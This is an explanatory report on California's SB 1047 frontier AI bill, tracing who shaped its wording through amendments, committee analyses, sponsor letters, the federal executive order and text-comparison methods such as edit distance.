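# Tracing who shaped the text of frontier AI bills through amendments, letters and lobbying records

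## How a bill gets its words and what it means to have shaped them

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws on the most powerful AI models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. A legislator introduces such a bill, but many others influence its wording, including advocacy groups, company lobbyists, committee staff and government lawyers. An attribution claim is a statement that a named actor is responsible for particular words in a bill, for instance that a company got a clause removed or that a nonprofit drafted a definition. Anyone checking such a claim has to work from successive printings of the bill, staff reports, letters and lobbying filings, hardly any of which were written to show who shaped the text.

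California's Senate Bill 1047 left an unusually full set of records. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it was amended ten times. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million, along with some models made by training a covered model further. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing the risk of "critical harm". That term meant mass casualties, certain kinds of damage of $500 million or more, or something comparably grave. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, required yearly outside audits from 2026, and let the state's Attorney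 General sue violators. The Senate passed an early version 32–1 on May 21, 2024. The Assembly passed a heavily amended version 48–16 on August 28, the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 a day later, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the news organisation's legislative database, includes the veto message, the printed versions of the bill and the staff reports.

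### From idea to enrolled text

Only a member of California's 40-seat Senate or 80-seat Assembly can introduce a bill, but anyone can suggest one. A chart by the California Assembly Rules Committee lists agencies, citizens, the governor and lobbyists as sources of suggestions. Capitol Weekly's *The life cycle of a bill in the California Legislature* says that whoever has the idea pitches it to a member, who agrees to become the bill's author. The author is the legislator who introduces the bill and controls most of its amendments, even if someone else wrote the text. A sponsor in California is an outside organisation that proposes a bill or formally backs it and works with the author, whereas in the US Congress a sponsor is a legislator. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which some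 official lists call Economic Security Project Action.

The request then goes to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn it into statutory language. Every bill and amendment must be in "Legislative Counsel form", which Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel* explains as a way to keep the state's statutes consistent. How much these lawyers contribute varies widely. Sometimes the legislator or sponsor knows exactly what language they want, according to the California Globe, a state politics news site. At other times they ask only for a bill that does a certain thing, and a deputy drafts it from scratch. Capitol Weekly notes that the office reviews and finalises the language even when an outside group supplies it. The first printed version may therefore combine a sponsor's substance with a drafter's phrasing. Phrases like "including, but not limited to", which occurs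 in SB 1047 and many other statutes, are boilerplate and don't help identify who shaped the text. The lawyers' exchanges with legislators are confidential, so the public rarely sees the original request.

After introduction, a bill normally waits 30 days, and its house's Rules Committee assigns it to one or more policy committees. The assignment determines which committee staff work on the text. The staff collect letters from supporters and opponents and write a committee analysis, a report for the members that often proposes amendments. According to the California State Senate's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*, the committee typically passes the bill as it is, passes it as amended, or amends it and sends it to another committee.

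The definition of "artificial intelligence" in SB 1047 came out of this stage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on April 2, reports that the committee worked out a new definition with the bill's author and other stakeholders. They took wording from the OECD and the European Union and added elements from NIST, the US standards agency. Most of the definition can therefore be traced to these sources, though the people who chose and combined the pieces were in Sacramento. The wording later changed from "may operate with varying levels of autonomy" in April to "varies in its level of autonomy" in the final bill. This edit made no obvious difference to the meaning, and the two texts don't show who made it or why.

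Bills that cost the state money, about 80 percent of the total by Capitol Weekly's estimate, also go to the Appropriations Committee of each house. Each committee puts the costlier bills on a list called the suspense file and decides them all in a single hearing, where the chair announces the results without further testimony. A bill can die there, pass, or pass with amendments whose text appears only some days later. Changes made at this stage are hard to trace. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047, written for a hearing on August 7, estimated that a proposed new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and its governing board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. It proposed no amendments. The committee passed the bill 11–3 the following week, and the version printed on August 19 no longer included the Division. Cost is one possible explanation and pressure from AI companies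 is another, but the committee's analysis doesn't help to decide between them.

Members can amend a bill again on the floor, the full meeting of the house, before the final vote. The Assembly amended SB 1047 again on August 22, six days before voting on it. Bills typically pick up further amendments in the second house because it repeats the whole sequence of committees and floor vote, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. The first house must then hold a concurrence vote, in which it can only accept or reject the other house's changes. The Senate's floor staff told members that the Assembly amendments "restructure the bill and drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers" but did not say who requested them. If the first house concurs, the text is final and goes to the governor as the enrolled bill. The governor cannot rewrite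 it, but can affect the wording a good deal by telling the bill's author months earlier what would draw a veto, usually without leaving a written record.

### Whose amendment it is

In California, amendments offered by a bill's author are distinct from those a committee makes a condition of passage. An author may revise the bill before a hearing for any reason, such as to fix a mistake, satisfy a sponsor or win over an opponent. A committee amendment starts with the staff or the chair. The committee analysis describes the amendment and contains a recommendation to pass the bill with that change. An author who refuses risks losing the vote, and authors usually accept. Both kinds of amendment look the same in the next printed version of the bill, so the committee analysis is the main place to find out which kind each one was.

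The amendments to SB 1047 include some attributed to a committee, some to the bill's author and some to both. In June 2024, the staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee presented a set of changes as the committee's own, including a power for the Frontier Model Division to update the definition of a covered model. They also recorded Wiener's promises to keep working with the committee on enforcement, whistleblower protection and other matters. Such promises are a softer condition than amendments because the bill can advance before the wording is settled. Two weeks later, the staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed the next round of changes, with the rewritten enforcement section and new jury instructions under "Author's amendments" and the whistleblower provisions under "Author/Committee amendments".

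An amendment is called an "author's amendment" because the author formally offers it, whether the idea came from a committee lawyer, a sponsor or a company. In the Judiciary analysis, for example, the staff call parts of the existing text confusing or more technical than necessary, then present author's amendments that fix those problems. The staff probably helped shape those amendments.

### Four different claims

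People who say that an organisation "shaped" a bill may mean that it wrote the words, asked for a change, got what it wanted, or caused the change. These are separate claims, and the first three can all be true when the fourth is false.

The auditing rule in SB 1047 shows that a group can ask for a change and get it without it being clear that the group caused it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the bill and wrote to suggest improvements, including a requirement for independent audits by third parties certified by the Frontier Model Division. In June the Assembly Privacy Committee proposed that from 2028 developers obtain a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division. At that point the institute had something very close to its request, in words the committee had put forward. It is much harder to tell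 whether the institute caused the change. The version of the bill it was commenting on already required the Division to set up an accreditation scheme for outside certifiers, so a duty to use them was a short step. The Senate Judiciary staff had also floated mandatory third-party audits in April, in the same analysis in which they quoted the institute's letter. They may have taken the idea from the letter, or they may have had it already and found the letter useful support.

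Influence, in the strict sense, means causing a change, so it is defined by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Let T be the text as it stands, T₀ the text that would have emerged without the actor's involvement, and P the text the actor wanted. The actor's influence is the difference between T and T₀. The match between T and P is called preference attainment, and it can be perfect even if the actor did not cause it.

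Suppose a bill requires developers to keep test records for ten years, and a company writes to the bill's author asking for three. The week before, a committee lawyer had noticed that a related statute uses three years and had sent Legislative Counsel an amendment to match it. The next printed version says three. Here P, T and T₀ are all three years, so the company's preference attainment is complete, but it had no influence. Now suppose there was no such lawyer, and the company met the author and persuaded them to reduce the period to eight years. The company fell five years short of its request but moved the text by two years. Counting satisfied requests would credit the company with more influence in the first case, although it influenced the text only in the second.

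Someone can also shape a bill by preventing a change to it. If a lobbyist talks the author out of an amendment, T₀ contains the amendment and T does not, and comparing printed versions will not reveal the lobbyist's influence.

Each claim calls for its own kind of record.

| Claim | Records that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The actor wrote the words | Drafts and letters with the same wording; labels in committee analyses; computer comparison of texts | Both texts may copy a third; Legislative Counsel may have rephrased the original |
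| The actor asked for the change | Dated letters, testimony, positions summarised in analyses | Private requests; lobbying filings show spending and seldom the wording sought |
| The actor got what it wanted | The request set beside later printed versions | The public request may differ from the real aim |
| The actor caused the change | Timing, participants' accounts, signs of what the author already planned | Nobody can observe the text that would have existed without the actor |

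The causal claim in the last row is the weak one. Evidence for the other three claims can make it more or less plausible, and a frank statement from a participant can help a lot, but participants have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part.

### Why people dispute the answer

The dispute over SB 1047 and its successors is largely about whether nonprofits and academics or the AI companies set the content of AI safety law. The official papers contain support for both views. On the first view, a small community with an unusual theory of risk wrote rules for an industry it did not belong to. All three sponsors of SB 1047 were advocacy organisations, and its listed supporters include AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, also endorsed the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology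 trade group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 forced developers "to engage in speculative fiction".

Yet Wiener defended the bill in the same document by saying its duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". The staff made a similar point. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The spring version of SB 1047 went further and told developers to follow guidance that included "industry best practices", so the leading companies' own practices would have helped define what the law required of everyone. A bill's author can offer this as reassurance that the burden is light, while a critic can take it as a sign that the regulated firms had set their own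 standard, which smaller rivals would then have to meet. The Chamber of Progress made both complaints, since it also argued that the bill gave the largest existing models special treatment and would entrench their makers.

The two sides disagree partly because they are making different claims. A nonprofit can write a clause that describes a practice some company invented, and a company can get a clause deleted that it had no part in writing. But they also disagree about what caused the changes to the bill, most of all in August 2024, when the Assembly cut back developers' duties. By July, Google had told the Assembly that it opposed the bill unless amended, and Meta had registered concerns. The two sides still dispute how much the companies were responsible for the cuts.

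## Where the first draft of SB 1047 came from

The text Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024 already had the parts that people later fought over, including the 10^26 threshold, the safety and security protocol and the Frontier Model Division. Some of its wording came almost unchanged from a federal executive order, and much of its outline came from an earlier Wiener bill. The bill's central test, which developers were to use to decide whether a model was dangerous, has no such obvious source, and the official papers don't name who drafted it.

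### What the list of sponsors proves

The printed bill names only legislators. The April 16, 2024 version lists Wiener as the member who introduced it and Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. The sponsors appear in the staff analyses. Under "Source" in the Senate floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, staff listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice.

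In these analyses, "Source" means the bill's sponsor, not the origin of its text. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee marked the same three groups as sponsors in their list of supporters. The "Source" entry is good evidence that the groups formally backed the bill and worked with Wiener. It doesn't show whether any of them wrote part of the bill, or whether they joined before or after a draft existed. It also lists the three as equals, though one may have done most of the work.

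The sponsors' own statements are not much more specific. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted all three groups. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, was pleased to see "youth input embedded in this landmark bill", which could refer to drafted text or to a conversation. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spoke of "Senator Wiener's legislation", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California praised Wiener for "spearheading" the effort. None of them claimed to have drafted any of the bill, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, since everyone quoted in a senator's press release has a reason to let the senator take the credit.

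One provision of the introduced bill fits one sponsor, Economic Security California Action, particularly well. It required frontier developers that sold access to their models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform price schedules, and it barred unlawful discrimination in price or access. These rules have little to do with catastrophes. The group defended them in its letter to the Judiciary Committee, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favour some competitors over others. It is a reasonable guess that the group brought the idea to Wiener, but only a guess, because the letter supported text already in print and Wiener gave much the same reason for the rules, that startups should have the same opportunities as larger companies.

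### The intent bill of 2023

Senator Scott Wiener made a first attempt in September 2023 with SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. This was an intent bill, which states what the Legislature means to do but contains no working rules. His office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that lawmakers sometimes use such bills to collect feedback before writing the full text. Wiener said the framework came out of consultation with "a broad array of experts in industry and academia", and promised to fill it in over the autumn with help from researchers, industry leaders, security experts and labour leaders.

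The press release named one of those consulted, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on how to test and control advanced AI. It quoted the Center's founder, Paul Christiano, in favour of requiring AI companies to adopt clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities early and responding to them. It mentioned none of the three groups that later sponsored SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 294, as Wiener's office outlined it | SB 1047 as introduced |
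|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models at the frontier, identified by the computing power used to train them; no figure | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common benchmarks |
| Developer's main duty | Disclose plans for testing, for responding to warning signs and for judging when new capabilities would be dangerous | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or else adopt security measures, a means of shutdown and a safety and security protocol |
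| Oversight | A reviewing body that assesses the disclosures and carries out audits as needed | A Frontier Model Division that reviews yearly certifications and issues standards |
| Liability | "Strong liability" for failing to take precautions | Suits by the Attorney General, with penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations |
| Cloud customers | "Know Your Customer" policies for services large enough to train frontier models | Records of identity, payment and access, with a seven-year retention period |
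| Public computing | CalCompute, a research cluster in the state's public universities | CalCompute, planned by consultants to the Department of Technology |
| Pricing | Not mentioned | Public price schedules and a ban on unlawful discrimination |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Protection for employees who report violations to the Attorney General |

Most of SB 1047's structure was therefore public five months before the bill existed. The changes made in those five months mainly added precision and force. The law firm Akin pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* that Wiener's outline did not define a "frontier" model, and SB 1047 supplied a definition. SB 294 would have required companies to disclose the conditions under which they thought it would be dangerous to go further. SB 1047 prohibited them from beginning training, or from releasing a model, while an unreasonable risk of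 critical harm remained. The sponsors are most likely to have contributed text to this change, which had to be written into statutory language.

CalCompute has the best-documented origin of any item in the table. Wiener's office said CalCompute built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud, which would give academics access to computing power that only large companies could afford. This acknowledgement of an academic source does not show that anyone at Stanford worked on the bill.

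### Wording from the federal executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, between the introduction of the two bills. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that SB 1047 drew heavily on the order. A comparison of the texts confirms this for the definitions and the record-keeping rules.

The order, available on the federal publishing site GovInfo, set reporting duties for any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 used the same number, with matching wording around it. The number alone would be weaker evidence of borrowing, because people nearly always discuss AI thresholds in powers of ten. The mention of integer operations is stronger evidence, since a drafter starting from scratch could easily have left it out.

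Whoever borrowed the threshold from the executive order also made changes that the order doesn't explain. The order used the threshold to trigger a duty to report, until the Secretary of Commerce could set technical conditions, while SB 1047 used it to trigger duties to secure, test and sometimes hold back a model. The bill left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

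SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster contains what looks like a copying error. The order defined a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 had the unusual phrase "transitively connected" and both numbers, but gave the network speed as "over 100 gigabits", which is an amount of data. Someone seems to have spelled out the abbreviation and left off "per second", which a later version restored. The bill also dropped the condition that the machines be in one place, which made the definition broader.

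Wiener had already proposed the rule on identifying customers in SB 294 in September 2023, a month before Biden signed his order, but the drafter of SB 1047 took the detailed list of records from that order. Both texts called for the customer's "telephonic contact information" and the "means and source of payment", including any "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier", as well as internet addresses and the time of each access. The two lists run in the same sequence and differ by only a few words. The order's list was meant for foreigners who opened accounts through foreign resellers of American cloud services. The drafter applied it to any prospective customer, American or foreign, whose computing use would be enough to train a covered model.

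An order that President Trump signed in January 2021, also on GovInfo, has nearly the same list as Biden's, so the language predates the Biden administration. Biden's order is still the more likely immediate source for SB 1047, because the bill also shares that order's threshold and definition of a cluster.

Other parts of the bill resemble the order less closely. Both texts define a model weight as "a numerical parameter" that "helps determine" a model's output, but the words around those phrases differ, so the bill's definition is probably a paraphrase. Both also list dangerous capabilities, in a similar sequence but in different words. The order's examples were making it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. SB 1047's list began with the same kinds of weapons, followed by cyberattacks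 that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and then equally costly conduct by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a human did it. The order's definition has no equivalent of the $500 million figure.

The most distinctive part of SB 1047, the "positive safety determination", didn't come from the order. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. Developers had to certify this determination under penalty of perjury or, if they couldn't make it, follow a protocol that met a long list of conditions, including giving enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

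Business groups opposed to the bill noted this difference in a letter to the Judiciary Committee. They granted that SB 1047 partly matched the White House order, but complained of "novel concepts" such as the hazardous capability and argued that the bill went further than any voluntary commitment or federal guidance. The groups had an interest in making the bill look extreme, but the texts support them on this point.

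### Company policies and academic proposals

Wiener and the sponsors preferred to stress that the duties were familiar. Encode Justice, for example, wrote that the bill promoted "best practices already in use by leading companies". The Judiciary staff compared the bill with the companies' White House commitments of July 2023. SB 1047's requirements for testing and for the protection of model weights share the commitments' ideas but not their wording. Its call for "administrative, technical, and physical" protections echoes standard wording in American data-security law.

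The bill more closely resembles the policies that companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company set out in advance which test results would call for stronger safeguards or a halt. SB 1047 similarly required a safety and security protocol that identified which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, and which conditions would require a full shutdown. The bill did not use Anthropic's numbered safety levels or OpenAI's scale of risk from low to critical, so here too there is a shared approach but no obvious sign of copying.

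The dates complicate the claim that the approach came from the companies. Wiener's office used the phrase "responsible scaling" when it announced SB 294, about a week before Anthropic published its policy. The Alignment Research Center, which Wiener had consulted, is a plausible common source. Its evaluation team published an explanation of responsible scaling policies later the same month. According to the Center for AI Safety's letter to the Judiciary Committee, that team, by then a separate nonprofit called METR, had done early safety testing on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. An idea that moved between a nonprofit and the companies whose models it tested can't be clearly credited to either side. Wiener's description of the bill's duties as an industry practice was fair but incomplete, because outside researchers had helped to shape the practice.

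The best-known academic proposal of 2023 was *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues at universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting to a regulator, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. SB 1047 shared the paper's general ideas of testing and oversight, and had standards, reports and an enforcement power, but it did not include licences, the paper's most controversial option. Developers would file certifications with the Frontier Model Division but would not need its permission to train or release a model. In the official file, the Judiciary staff also quoted a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in support of early regulation. That report cannot have been a source for the first draft, because the think tank published it in March 2024, a month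 after Wiener introduced the bill.

Hinton and Bengio were the bill's most famous academic supporters, and press coverage often mentioned them alongside it. Wiener's office listed them as scientists who had spoken out for the bill, separately from its sponsors. Hinton called the bill's approach "very sensible". Bengio described it as a step toward "the requirements that I've recommended to legislators", which suggests that the bill was in line with his advice. Neither claimed to have drafted any of it. Among researchers outside the sponsoring groups, Christiano has the best-documented part in the bill's origins, but the record shows only consultation on SB 294.

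### The claim that advocates wrote the bill

By the summer of 2024, critics were saying that effective altruists had written SB 1047. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, funded the Center for AI Safety. It also quoted Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". Tan's remark was about who backed the bill, not who drafted it.

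As SB 1047 neared its last votes, the policy writer Dean W. Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted the bill "in all but name". The best evidence in the article is a statement by Calvin, who said the Center set up its Action Fund after many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, to have "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". This first-hand account describes a close working relationship and suggests that the approach came at least partly from Wiener's side.

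Ball's other evidence concerns motives and relationships. Open Philanthropy had given nearly $10 million to the Center and $500,000 to California YIMBY, a pro-housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the new law, and he later announced a plan to divest from it. These facts may help explain why Wiener listened to the Center, or why the Center wanted a bill. They don't connect anyone to a particular clause, and Ball does not reproduce a draft or any correspondence.

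Still, the Center's staff may well have supplied statutory language. Sponsors in California often do, and the Action Fund existed for this kind of work. The passages that match Biden's order are consistent with this, because a sponsor's lawyer could have copied them as easily as one of Wiener's staff or a deputy in the Office of Legislative Counsel could.

The broader claim that the movement supplied the bill's whole content is much harder to defend. The record-keeping rules for cloud companies go back to a Trump order on foreign cyberattacks, CalCompute goes back to Stanford, and the pricing rules probably came from a group concerned with concentrated markets. Ball's answer on the computing threshold is that the White House had itself adopted the thinking of AI safety groups. That may be right, but it needs evidence of influence in Washington. Ball also reports that in 2024 the Center proposed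 strict rules for models above 10^23 operations. If so, SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher than the one its supposed drafters wanted, although a sponsor may settle for what a legislature is likely to pass.

Wiener and the sponsors gave a different account, in which the senator consulted widely, built on the White House order and wrote industry practice into law. Even *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin's public explanation of the latest changes for the Action Fund in August 2024, described them as Wiener's amendments, made after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. People in Sacramento normally speak of an author's bill this way, and the sponsors could still have drafted much of the text. "Positive safety determination" would be the best phrase to search for in any memo or draft from before February 2024, since neither the federal order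 nor the White House commitments contain it.

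## Comparing the printed versions from February to July 2024

The California Legislature reprints a bill each time it amends it, so the first version containing a phrase dates that phrase to within a few weeks. SB 1047 went through nine printed versions between February 7 and July 3, 2024. Amendments turned the "positive safety determination" at the centre of the first draft into an optional exemption and then removed it. The versions show when each change happened, and a committee analysis also gives the reasons for the removal.

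### Lining up the versions

Comparing the versions begins with matching provisions by their content, because one new paragraph can renumber everything after it. For example, the April 16 version replaced the definition of "positive safety determination" with one of "limited duty exemption". The bill lists its definitions alphabetically, so the new one went in at (o) instead of (s), and the four definitions previously at (o) through (r) each moved down a letter with their text unchanged.

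Renumbering can also hide a real change. Until May, the Frontier Model Division had to review its guidance under "paragraphs (3) and (13)" every two years. In the May 16 version, the list became "(3), (5), and (10)". Paragraph (13) had become (10) because three earlier paragraphs were removed, but paragraph (5), on guidance about AI emergencies, was new to the list. The Division now had to review that guidance every two years too.

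Once the provisions are lined up, each difference is an insertion, a deletion, a substitution or a move. SB 1047 has examples of all four:

- **Insertion:** a new subdivision on April 30 delayed most penalties until 2026.
- **Deletion:** the words "in 2024" disappeared from the computing threshold on April 8.
- **Substitution:** "shall" became "may" in the rule on safety determinations on April 16.
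- **Move:** a rule on keeping customers' internet addresses went up a list on June 20 with its wording intact.

The last step is to record the date of each change and, if a committee analysis or similar document shows who offered the amendment, whether it was the bill's author or a committee.

Official printings strike through deleted words and italicize new ones. CalMatters' copies lose this formatting, so part of the June 5 text reads "a covered model has does not have a hazardous capability". Anyone comparing these copies by computer has to remove the deleted words first, or each version will seem to contain text that was just cut from it.

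### Measuring the size of a change

Minimum edit distance is the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one text into another. In a common version named after the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, inserting or deleting a word costs 1, replacing a word costs 2, and leaving it alone costs nothing. Let D(i, j) be the cheapest way to turn the first i words of the old text into the first j words of the new one. It is the smallest of three numbers:

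- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes an old word
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a new word
- D(i−1, j−1), plus 0 if the two words match or 2 if they differ

On April 16 the words "model shall determine" became "model may determine". The table lists the old words down the side and the new words across the top. Each cell gives the edit distance between the old words up to that row and the new words up to that column.

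| | (start) | model | may | determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| shall | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| determine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The distance is 2, the number in the bottom right corner. Tracing back to the top left through the steps that add the least to the distance recovers the edits: keep "model", replace "shall" with "may", and keep "determine".

This method exaggerates the effect of moving text because it treats a moved passage as a deletion and an insertion. The rule on internet addresses has 22 words, so its move on June 20 could add up to 44 to the distance. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) introduced the program DocuToads, which counts such a change as a single move. DocuToads ignores matching runs of fewer than five words, since common phrases would otherwise look like moved text.

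Hermansson and Cross tested both methods against amendments that people had coded by hand. Their first test used 20 European Union laws on which the Council and the Parliament had to negotiate a joint text. Earlier researchers had found 525 amendments in these laws. Across 60 pairs of documents, the DocuToads distance predicted the number of hand-coded amendments with an R-squared of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The Levenshtein distance reached 0.73. For individual articles of the laws, the figures were 0.76 and 0.70.

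The second test used 66 German bills, for which other researchers had counted the articles that parliament changed. DocuToads matched those counts with an R-squared of 0.87 when an article needed more than 25 edits to qualify as changed. This slightly overstates the match, because Hermansson and Cross chose the cut-off that gave the best fit. The total number of edited words predicted the number of changed articles poorly, with an R-squared of 0.26. The hand coding counted each changed article once, whether it had a few new words or thousands.

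Hermansson and Cross also examined the 100 EU articles on which DocuToads and the human coders disagreed most. In 39, both found the same change but assigned it to different, neighbouring articles. In 31, the coders counted a small change of wording as an amendment. In 15, the program found substantive changes that the coders missed. Software is therefore a good way to catch every change, but someone still has to judge what each one does.

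Edit distance doesn't reliably show how much an amendment changes a bill's meaning. The June 5 version of SB 1047 changed a condition that a model "does not have greater" capability than another to one that it "has an equal or lesser" capability, an edit distance of 9 with no obvious effect on the meaning. Replacing "shall" with "may" had a distance of only 2 but turned a duty into an option. Hermansson and Cross warn about this problem, especially with numbers and negations, where one word can change a budget or reverse a rule.

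### The nine versions

Each printed version opens with a summary by the Legislative Counsel, followed by the full text. Neither gives the reason for an amendment, so the evidence in the last column comes from the committee analyses and the bill's timetable.

| Version | Main changes | Evidence of origin |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | First text | Wiener introduced it |
| March 20 | "Systems" becomes "Models" in the act's title; no change to developers' duties in the official summary | None in the printed text |
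| April 8 | New definition of AI; "in 2024" deleted from the threshold | Senate Judiciary staff described the new definition as joint work with Wiener and others |
| April 16 | Safety determination becomes an optional exemption; narrower list of guidance that developers must follow | None in the printed text |
| April 30 | Penalties phased in | None in the printed text |
| May 16 | Frontier Model Division loses three tasks | None in the printed text |
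| June 5 | $100 million cost test; line between derivative and new models; narrower shutdown rule | Printed after the Senate vote and before the first Assembly hearing |
| June 20 | Exemption abolished; outside audits mandatory | Assembly Privacy Committee amendments |
| July 3 | Annual audit replaces certificate; new enforcement and whistleblower sections | Assembly Judiciary staff credited enforcement to the author, and whistleblower rules to the author and committee |

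The Division lost three tasks on May 16: running confidential forums where developers could share safety practices, advising the Legislature, and monitoring the AI market and its risks. All three would have taken staff time, so saving money is a plausible reason for removing them, though this is only an inference from the kind of tasks removed.

The April 16 change to the guidance rules bears more directly on the dispute over whose ideas the bill contained. Developers without an exemption had to follow "covered guidance", which at first included practices recognised by experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector" and the standards of outside bodies. Although advocacy groups sponsored the bill, the April 16 amendment removed both. It kept guidance from NIST and the Division, along with the "industry best practices" of comparable developers. The printed version doesn't show whether a company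 asked for the change or a lawyer thought "generally recognized by relevant experts" was too vague to enforce.

### The threshold, derivative models and shutdown

The definition of a covered model changed twice before the June hearing. Before April 8, the first of its two tests covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Read literally, that could have excluded any model trained later, although the second test, based on performance, might still have covered it. The April 8 version removed this doubt by deleting "in 2024".

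The June 5 change was much larger. It removed the performance test and required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs at average cloud prices. The bill no longer covered a developer that matched the performance of a 10^26 model with less computing power, or one that used more than 10^26 operations after falling prices had brought the cost below $100 million. The new test gave small companies a simple reassurance, and the Privacy Committee's staff relied on it two weeks later when they told members that the bill's requirements were "not onerous".

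The June 5 text also set the first limit on the original developer's responsibility for modified models. Until then, a "derivative model" included any modified copy of another model, and the definition excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model, so the original developer kept some responsibility for what others did to its model, however much they changed it. Under the new text, a model was no longer a derivative if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original.

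The shutdown rule raised a similar problem for open-source developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Through May, a "full shutdown" meant stopping a model and all its copies on computers in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. The June 5 version limited this to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models released under a licence that the licensor did not grant at its discretion or negotiate separately, as is usually the case with open-source licences.

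Developers also gained from a change in how penalties were calculated. Penalties had been a percentage of the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, but now depended only on the cost of the computing power used to train it.

The timing suggests that Wiener offered the June 5 changes himself, since no Assembly committee had yet heard the bill. He may have been responding to open-source developers. In a letter for a coalition of trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, conceded that recent amendments took "important steps in responding to the open-source community". The Chamber had no reason to flatter the bill, so its description is fairly good evidence of how people in Sacramento understood the changes. The Chamber didn't say which open-source developers Wiener had heard from.

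### The Privacy Committee's reasons

The Assembly Privacy Committee's analysis for the June 18 hearing is unusually helpful for tracing who shaped the bill. It names the two staff members who prepared it, Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, explains the committee's amendments under separate headings, and prints a draft of most of the amended bill.

Several of the amendments closed loopholes that the staff had found in the June 5 text:

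- **Copies.** Derivative models were exempt from most of the bill, and an unaltered copy counted as a derivative. A developer could train a model, copy it to other hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.
- **Developers.** The definition of "developer" excluded computing clusters. The staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the law by buying a cluster and using it only to train its own model. The new definition covered whoever performed the initial training, or enough fine-tuning to create a new covered model.
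- **The ban on dangerous releases.** Developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff looked up the word in the Merriam-Webster dictionary and concluded that it might only require developers to try. They replaced it with "shall not".

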